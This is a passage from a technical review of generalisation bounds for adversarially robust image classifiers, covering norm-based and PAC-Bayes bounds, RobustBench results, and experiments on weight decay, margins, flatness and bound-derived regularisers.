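The classifier's error is larger on the sample than on new data, the opposite of overfitting. Even a one-sided bound has the same problem if it uses Rademacher complexity, because the coin flips are symmetric and the same quantity bounds the gap in both directions. In this example, the complexity is close to 1/2.

The weight vector in this example has length 60, mostly because of noise, so an $\ell_2$ attack of radius 0.1 lowers every margin by 6. Training margins fall from 36 to 30, and margins on new inputs fall from 4 to −2. The robust training error is therefore zero, but the robust test error is almost 100%. The noise in the weights hardly affects clean accuracy but makes the classifier vulnerable to attack, so any valid bound on the robust error must be nearly vacuous here.

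Nagarajan and Kolter's result does not rule out uniform convergence for training with explicit regularisation such as weight decay, which Xiao and colleagues used. It also concerns classifiers with a small test error, whereas VGG-19 has a robust test error of 59%.

One objection is that, by a classical theorem, a classification problem is learnable only if uniform convergence holds. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) answers that this does not settle the matter for one algorithm on one distribution, because learnability requires success on every distribution. Nagarajan notes that an algorithm can generalise well on simple distributions without uniform convergence.

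Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy gave a more constructive reply in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence* (2020). They apply uniform convergence to a simpler stand-in for the trained classifier and then bound the difference between the two. In the linear example, deleting the noise from the weights leaves a classifier that is the same for every sample, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to it. The deletion hardly changes the outputs on new inputs. Under attack, this particular stand-in no longer works. Its weight vector has length 20, so an attack of radius 0.1 lowers its margins only from 4 to 2. The trained classifier is not robust, so a bound for this robust stand-in gives little information about it.

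### What an attack can and cannot measure

In the VGG-19 results, 58.92% of the test images were misclassified under a 40-step PGD attack. A stronger attack might cause more errors, so the true robust error is at least this large. A certificate gives an upper bound on the error. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) points out that accuracy under AutoAttack is never lower than certified accuracy.

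For some networks, proven robust accuracy is close to measured accuracy under attack. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, lists a five-layer network with 32.64% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 and a proven robust accuracy of 32.24%, so its true robust accuracy is known to within half a percentage point. But its clean accuracy is only 44.73%. For its most accurate robust networks, the leaderboard gives accuracy under attack but no proven figure.

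Weak attacks have many times led researchers to overestimate robustness. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) recounts how Croce and Hein ran their attack, AutoAttack, on 49 published deterministic defences. Robust accuracy was lower than the original papers reported for all but one. The drop was more than 10 percentage points in 13 cases and more than 30 in eight.

AutoAttack can miss successful attacks too, so RobustBench also accepts results from attacks designed for a particular defence. One such attack lowered the robust accuracy of MeanSparse, which adds an extra operation to a trained network, from 75.28% to 73.10%. An attack transferred from another network lowered the robust accuracy of a defence based on differential equations from 71.28% to 64.20%.

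A stronger attack would change the measured gap too. If it made VGG-19 misclassify another 3% of test images and another 1% of training images, the gap would grow by two percentage points. This uncertainty is far smaller than the difference between the measured gap and the bound.

### Robust accuracy in 2025 and 2026

VGG-19's robust accuracy of 41% is far below the current best. Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, reached 74.97% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. They trained a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, for 10,000 epochs with the help of 50 million synthetic images. The top entry on RobustBench in April 2026 had 73.71%.

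In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) trained classifiers to match the internal representations of a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise. They tested the method on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, a much larger dataset with 1,000 classes. Their ImageNet networks started from weights pretrained on other images.

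| Network | Attack radius ($\ell_\infty$) | Synthetic images | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ViT-L/2 (Wu and colleagues) | 8/255 | 50 million | 95.76% | 74.97% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-94-16 (RobustBench) | 8/255 | 300 million | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, ViT-B/2 (Huang and colleagues) | 8/255 | 50 million | 95.13% | 72.03% |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-B (Huang and colleagues) | 4/255 | 4 million | 76.30% | 56.42% |
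| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 (Huang and colleagues) | 4/255 | 4 million | 76.86% | 55.53% |

These results are well above average. Bunzel gives a mean robust accuracy of 53.44% for the 98 CIFAR-10 networks on RobustBench at this radius and 46.69% for the 30 ImageNet networks. Perfect robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 may not be possible at a radius of 8/255. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) cites an estimate, from work on larger models and datasets, that robust accuracy plateaus near 90%, partly because some of the attacked images also fool people.

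Researchers report the gap in robust accuracy between training and test images much less often than they report test accuracy. RobustBench records clean and robust accuracy only on test images, so its rankings do not show how much of the remaining error is a generalisation gap. For work from 2020 and 2021, Xiao and colleagues give a robust accuracy of about 80% on training images and 60% on test images, compared with nearly 100% and 47% for the earlier ResNet. The gap therefore shrank by about 33 points, of which 13 came from better test accuracy and 20 from a worse fit to the training images.

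A network can also have a small gap and a high error. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* reports a gap of 2.51 points on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, compared with 14.32 points for an earlier method, UIAT. Accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 30.98% to 36.20%, so the new network still misclassifies almost two thirds of attacked test images.

### Early stopping and more data

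Part of the gap comes from robust overfitting late in training. Early stopping, which keeps an earlier version of the network, avoids some of it. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020), early stopping reduced the robust test error on CIFAR-10 from 31.1% to 28.4% under an $\ell_2$ attack of radius 128/255. Xiao and colleagues trained until the robust training error was almost zero, so robust overfitting probably had nearly its full effect on their VGG-19.

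Training on more data helps much more. RobustBench lists two WideResNet-70-16 networks from the same 2020 paper. The one trained with additional images has a robust accuracy of 65.87%, compared with 57.14% for the one trained on CIFAR-10 alone.

Synthetic images can replace most of the real training images. Wu and colleagues varied the share that was synthetic and kept the network and the number of epochs fixed. They measured robust accuracy with 40 steps of PGD, which is a weaker test than AutoAttack.

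| Share of synthetic images | Clean accuracy | PGD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.16% | 56.85% |
| 10% | 88.89% | 62.63% |
| 50% | 93.28% | 71.29% |
| 90% | 94.40% | 73.77% |
| 100% | 94.41% | 73.56% |

They did not use early stopping, so the improvement of 17 points comes from the data. The network trained only on synthetic images did almost as well as the best mixture, although the diffusion model that generated those images was trained on CIFAR-10. They do not report robust training accuracy, so the table shows better performance on test images but not the size of the gap between robust training and test accuracy.

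None of these methods makes the norm-based bound informative. If early stopping halved the norm of every layer in VGG-19 and left the margin unchanged, the ratio of norm product to margin would fall from $10^{12}$ to about 2 million. Dividing by $\sqrt{50{,}000}$ would still leave 8,500, before the factors for width and input size.

With 300 million training images, the logarithmic version of the bound would fall from 740 to about 9.5 for a network with 20 million weights and the same norms. This is much closer to the useful range, but still 19 times the largest possible complexity. The norms may also grow with the amount of data, as they did in Nagarajan and Kolter's experiments.

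Putting the number of synthetic images into the theorem raises a further problem. The images are independent draws from the diffusion model's distribution, not from the distribution of real photographs, so the theorem would bound the robust error on new synthetic images. To bound the error on real photographs, we would also have to bound the difference in robust error between the two distributions, and generating more images does not reduce that difference.

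## Do the quantities in the bounds predict which models generalise?

A bound of $10^{17}$ on a quantity that cannot exceed 1/2 could still be useful, but only if networks with larger bounds tend to have larger robust gaps. We could then use the bound to choose between two trained networks, or add its main terms to the training loss as a penalty. No theorem guarantees this relationship, so we have to look at experiments.

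### Norms and margins in 88 networks

Xiao and colleagues compared conventional and adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They trained VGG networks of four depths, from VGG-11 to VGG-19, on 10,000 to 50,000 images. For each of their 88 networks, they computed the ratio of norm product to margin, which is the part of their bound that depends on training.

The ratio was consistently larger after adversarial training, and most of the difference came from the norms. For VGG-19 on CIFAR-10, the plotted margins lie between about 4.5 and 8, so differences in margin can change the ratio by less than a factor of two. The norm products range over about two orders of magnitude. Setting γ at the 1st or 3rd percentile of the training margins instead of the 5th made little difference.

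The ratio doesn't rank networks of different depths correctly. It is at least a thousand times larger for VGG-19 than for VGG-11, yet the plotted gaps of the two networks cover nearly the same range. Xiao and colleagues note that larger networks naturally have larger norms, and compare only networks with the same architecture.

They also plot the gap and the ratio against the number of training images, but do not discuss the trend or compute a correlation. Their CIFAR-100 accuracies allow a rough check. When the training set grew from 10,000 to 50,000 images, VGG-19's clean accuracy after conventional training rose from 32% to 62%, and its robust accuracy after adversarial training rose from 12% to 21%. If the networks fitted nearly all their training images, the ordinary gap fell from about 68 to 38 percentage points, and the robust gap from about 88 to 79.

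A bound proportional to $1/\sqrt n$ would fall by 55% over this range if the norms and margins stayed fixed. The ordinary gap fell by 44%, but the robust gap fell by only 10%. The bound would therefore fall by the same proportion as the robust gap only if the ratio of norms to margin doubled. Xiao and colleagues warn that even 50,000 CIFAR-100 images are too few to train these networks well, which makes trends in the norms hard to interpret.

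### From ordered bounds to ordered gaps

To explain why adversarially trained networks have larger gaps, Xiao and colleagues write each bound as a product CW. W is the ratio of norms to margin, and C contains everything that does not depend on training. They then treat the gaps as proportional to the bounds:

$$\text{robust gap}\propto C_{\rm adv}W,\qquad \text{ordinary gap}\propto C_{\rm std}W .$$

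For the two VGG-19 networks described earlier, this correctly orders three gaps: the adversarially trained network's robust gap (58.9 points), its ordinary gap (26.3 points) and the conventionally trained network's ordinary gap (10.5 points).

A network with a smaller bound can have a larger generalisation gap. Suppose one network has a gap of 0.3 and a bound of 10, and another has a gap of 0.1 and a bound of 1,000. Both bounds are true, but ranking the networks by their bounds puts them in the wrong order.

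Since $C_{\rm adv}$ is larger than $C_{\rm std}$, the conventionally trained network should have a larger robust gap than ordinary gap, but its robust gap, the fourth gap in the experiment, is zero. Xiao and colleagues exclude this case as degenerate because the attack succeeds on every training image. That is reasonable, but it means the proportionality can hold at best among networks that fit their training data about equally well.

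The two values of C also come from different proofs, $C_{\rm std}$ from the width-free bound of Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir, and $C_{\rm adv}$ from the weight cover, which has a factor of h. For the earlier ten-layer network of width 1,000, $C_{\rm adv}$ is about 1,600 times $C_{\rm std}$, but if we use the weight cover for both, the attack raises C by only about 3%. The adversarially trained VGG-19's robust gap is 2.2 times its ordinary gap, which matches neither number. Both gaps are for the same network, so the norms are the same, and within this bound the difference must come mostly from the smaller margins on attacked images.

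Adversarial and conventional training also differ in many ways besides the norms. Any quantity that is larger under adversarial training would rank the two groups correctly, even computing time, which is larger because each update needs 20 extra attack steps. A better test compares networks that differ in fewer respects.

### Weight decay

Weight decay changes the norms while leaving the architecture, data and attack the same. Xiao and colleagues adversarially trained VGG-16 and VGG-19 with and without it. Weight decay reduced both the norm product and the robust gap, which is better evidence that the two are linked than the comparison between training methods.

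However, the robust gap varies far less than the norm product. The plotted gaps all lie between about 58 and 70 points, while the norm products range over about three orders of magnitude for VGG-16 and five for VGG-19. The number of training images also varies, but this changes the bound by a factor of only 2.2. So the norm product may predict whether the gap grows or shrinks, but not by how much.

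In a second experiment, they increased the weight decay for VGG-16 from 0.001 to 0.009. Their usual setting was 0.0005.

| Weight decay | Result |
|---|---|
| 0.0005 | Best robust accuracy |
| 0.001 | Very low training error, large robust gap |
| 0.003 to 0.007 | Smallest robust gaps |
| 0.006 and above | Negative margin, so the ratio of norms to margin is negative too |
| 0.009 | Training and test errors both 90%, no better than guessing |

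(The main text puts complete failure at 0.01, but the appendix already reports it at 0.009.)

Robust accuracy was best at 0.0005, so the smaller gaps at higher settings came from a worse fit to the training images, not from better test performance. At 0.009 the gap is zero and the network is useless. From 0.006 upwards, the attack succeeds on more than 5% of the training images, so γ is negative and the ratio can't predict anything. Some of the smallest gaps are in this range.

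Even the lowest norm that Xiao and colleagues report for adversarial training, $6.0\times10^{12}$ at a weight decay of 0.004, was about three times the $1.9\times10^{12}$ for conventional training. They also say that the norm falls steadily as weight decay rises, which conflicts with a minimum at 0.004. The figure may be the ratio of norms to margin. They suggest that networks with small norms cannot fit attacked images, but say testing this would take much larger experiments. If they are right, the difficulty of the task could cause both the large norms and the large generalisation gap. Shrinking the weights would then reduce the gap mainly by making the network fit the training images less well.

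### Margins and flatness

A bound proportional to 1/γ suggests that models with larger margins have smaller generalisation gaps. Kim, Park and colleagues examined margins and other proposed measures in *Fantastic robustness measures* (2024). According to Xu and Zhang's *Understanding Adversarially Robust Generalization via Weight-Curvature Index* (2024), the study found that no single measure estimates robust generalisation perfectly.

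They report that margin often had a strong negative correlation with the robust gap, but that increasing the margin beyond some point made robust generalisation worse. These findings seem to conflict, because a negative correlation means that networks with larger margins had smaller gaps, as the bound suggests. Both could be true if training for very large margins leaves a network with a small gap but poor accuracy, as strong weight decay does.

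Other researchers have looked at flatness, meaning how little the loss rises when the weights change slightly. PAC-Bayes bounds are lower for flatter solutions, but Xu and Zhang cite work in which flatness correlates poorly with robust generalisation and sharper solutions sometimes have smaller generalisation gaps.

### The weight-curvature index

Xu and Zhang's own measure combines norms with flatness. In a PAC-Bayes bound, adding Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma_k^2$ to layer k has two effects. It reduces the layer's contribution to the KL term, $\|W_k\|_F^2/(2\lambda\sigma_k^2)$, where λ is a positive constant in the bound. It also raises the training loss by up to about $\sigma_k^2\,\mathrm{Tr}(H_k)$, where $H_k$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss in that layer's weights. The noise level that minimises the sum makes it proportional to the square root of $\|W_k\|_F^2\,\mathrm{Tr}(H_k)$.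 Adding up the layers gives the index:

$$\mathrm{WCI}=\sum_k\sqrt{\|W_k\|_F^2\,\mathrm{Tr}(H_k)} .$$

Rescaling the layers of a ReLU network against each other does not change the index, because the change in each layer's norm cancels the change in its curvature. But the index is not a bound on the gap, because its derivation leaves out the difference in expected loss between the trained network and its noisy versions.

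Xu and Zhang tracked one architecture, a ResNet-18, over 200 epochs of adversarial training on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN (images of house numbers). The index and the gap rose together during robust overfitting, and the pattern was similar with several kinds of regularisation and data augmentation. Xu and Zhang describe the correlation as strong because the curves look alike.

However, two curves from one training run are weak evidence. The learning rate falls at epoch 100, and any two quantities that rise afterwards will appear related. The curves show whether the index follows a single network over time, but not whether it can rank different networks. The definition of the gap is also unclear, because the appendix defines it as the difference between clean and robust error, not between training and test error.

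Xu and Zhang found that the weight norms dominated the index early in training, but the curvature became more important after epoch 100, when robust overfitting set in. A bound based only on norms could therefore miss much of the change in this phase.

They also adjusted the learning rate whenever the index exceeded a threshold. The table gives robust test accuracy on CIFAR-10 for this schedule and two others.

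| Learning-rate schedule | Best epoch | Final epoch | Decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, with two cuts | 53.04% | 46.35% | 6.69 |
| Cyclic | 52.02% | 50.85% | 1.17 |
| Controlled by the index | 53.80% | 52.98% | 0.82 |

The final accuracy is 6.6 points higher than with the standard schedule, but the best accuracy is only 0.8 points higher. Early stopping with the standard schedule would give 53.04%, about the same as the new method's final result. Thresholds from 10 to 100 worked about equally well, so the benefit does not seem to depend on the exact value of the index. The benefit may come from adjusting the learning rate late in training.

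### A correlation that changes sign

*Boosting Adversarial Training via Fisher-Rao Norm-based Regularization* (Yin and Ruan, 2024) uses a different measure of complexity, the Fisher–Rao norm. For a ReLU network, this is the root-mean-square rate at which the loss changes when we scale all the weights up together. From it the paper derives a quantity Γ that depends only on the logits for clean training images. Each image's logit gap is the largest absolute difference between the correct class's logit and any other. If the gap averages 6 on correctly classified images and 4 on misclassified ones, Γ is 6/4 − 1 = 0.5.

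(One step in the derivation is not valid in general. It bounds the norm, a root mean square, by an average of score differences. If the differences for two images are 0 and 20, and the second image is confidently misclassified, the root mean square is 14.1 and the average is only 10. The measured correlations do not depend on this step.)

Yin and Ruan varied the width of small fully connected networks from 50 to 5,000 units and the weight of the attacked images in the training loss from 0.1 to 1. Networks with a larger Γ tended to have larger gaps after 10 epochs but smaller gaps after 1,000. Yin and Ruan judged both relationships from plots.

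The "gap" in this experiment is the difference in clean cross-entropy loss between adversarially and conventionally trained networks. It therefore measures how much adversarial training raises the loss on clean images, not the robust generalisation gap.

Yin and Ruan consider the change of sign consistent with their theorem, as a correlation of either sign would be. The theorem gives an upper and a lower bound on the Rademacher complexity. As Γ grows with everything else fixed, the upper bound rises and the lower bound falls, so the complexity may move in either direction. The upper bound changes three times as fast as the lower bound when the network misclassifies 90% of its training images, and a third as fast when it misclassifies 10%. This explains why Yin and Ruan expected a positive correlation early and a negative one later, but it doesn't imply either.

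### Width, depth and concave certificates

Bounds with explicit factors for width and depth also suggest that larger networks have larger gaps. *Concave Certificates* calls this counter-intuitive, because a network's Lipschitz constant limits how much an attack can raise its loss, and this constant need not grow with the network's size. In the MNIST experiments described earlier, the gap between training and test accuracy did not grow sharply with width or depth.

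This counts against using the explicit factors to rank networks. The whole bound might still rank them correctly, because the norms also change with width and could offset the factor of h. The paper presents the experiments as a check on its own result about another quantity, the difference between adversarial and ordinary Rademacher complexity.

That result replaces the Lipschitz constant with a curve. For each example, the largest increase in loss that an attacker can cause depends on the distance t that the attacker moves the input. The curve is the smallest concave function of t that lies above these increases for all examples. It bounds how much an attack can raise the average training loss, even if the attacker moves some inputs further than others, as long as the average distance stays within a fixed limit.

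The sigmoid function's steepest slope is 1/4, so its Lipschitz bound allows the output to change by 2 when the input moves by 8. But the sigmoid levels off near 0 and 1, so its output can change by at most about 0.96 over that distance. Multiplying Lipschitz constants through many layers does not account for this levelling-off, and the resulting error can differ between networks.

The paper's new generalisation bound has a serious weakness because it shrinks roughly as $n^{-1/d}$ instead of $1/\sqrt n$. For MNIST, with $n = 60{,}000$ images and $d = 784$ pixels, these factors are 0.986 and 0.004. More data therefore hardly improves the new bound, although the paper argues that the bound can still help analyse some networks with many more weights than training examples.

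### Training methods derived from bounds

If reducing a term in a bound makes networks more robust, that may look like evidence for the bound. Yin and Ruan's method, Logit-Oriented Adversarial Training, is designed to lower Γ in the first epoch and raise it in roughly the last ten epochs of a 110-epoch run. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy before and after adding the simpler version of their penalty. TRADES and MART are variants of adversarial training, and FGSM is the one-step fast gradient sign attack.

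| Network and training method | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, standard adversarial training | 59.99% → 61.80% | 44.94% → 46.50% |
| ResNet-18, TRADES | 57.89% → 62.19% | 52.00% → 49.77% |
| ResNet-18, MART | 62.41% → 62.61% | 51.65% → 51.89% |
| ResNet-50, standard adversarial training | 60.79% → 62.34% | 46.03% → 48.14% |
| WideResNet-34-10, TRADES | 63.45% → 63.34% | 48.15% → 47.60% |

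The penalty improves standard adversarial training by one to two points but makes TRADES less robust to PGD. For ResNet-18 with TRADES, accuracy rises by 4.3 points under the weak one-step attack and falls by 2.2 under the stronger one. Under AutoAttack, with a million synthetic images, the penalty lowers a WideResNet-28-10's accuracy from 59.44% to 58.12% with TRADES and raises it from 57.08% to 57.44% with MART.

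With standard adversarial training of ResNet-18, using only the early part of the penalty lowered PGD accuracy from 44.94% to 43.86%, while using only the late part raised it to 45.18%. The correlations that motivated the method came from small fully connected networks, so they may not carry over to architectures such as ResNet-18.

*S2O* derives its penalty from a PAC-Bayes bound in which the noise in different weights can be correlated. Correlation enters the bound through the determinant and spectral norms of correlation matrices. These are expensive to compute during training, so the method replaces them in several steps:

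1. It substitutes the squared Frobenius norm of the correlation matrix. The paper proves that this moves in the right direction when all the correlations are equal, and supports the general case with simulations on 9 × 9 matrices.
2. It estimates the correlations from the inverse of the loss's second-derivative matrix.
3. It approximates that matrix by a product of two smaller ones, one for the layer's inputs and one for the loss's curvature in its outputs.
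4. It keeps only the matrix for the inputs.

The final penalty discourages certain correlations between the units that feed into each layer, on both clean and attacked images. The paper reports that this improves robustness, both alone and combined with other adversarial training methods. But the penalty only approximates the bound, through several steps, and reducing these correlations could help for reasons unrelated to the bound. The bound also still contains the product of spectral norms, so reducing the correlation terms does not make it informative.

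A more basic problem with treating such a gain as confirmation is that we can choose the noise in a PAC-Bayes bound freely. Independent noise minimises both correlation terms in the *S2O* bound, and we can choose it for any trained network, whether or not training used the penalty. The best bound is then, up to constants and logarithms, the one that Xiao, Sun and Luo had already proved for independent noise. The penalty can lower that bound only by changing the trained network's norms or margins, so a gain in robust accuracy does not show that the correlation terms explain generalisation.
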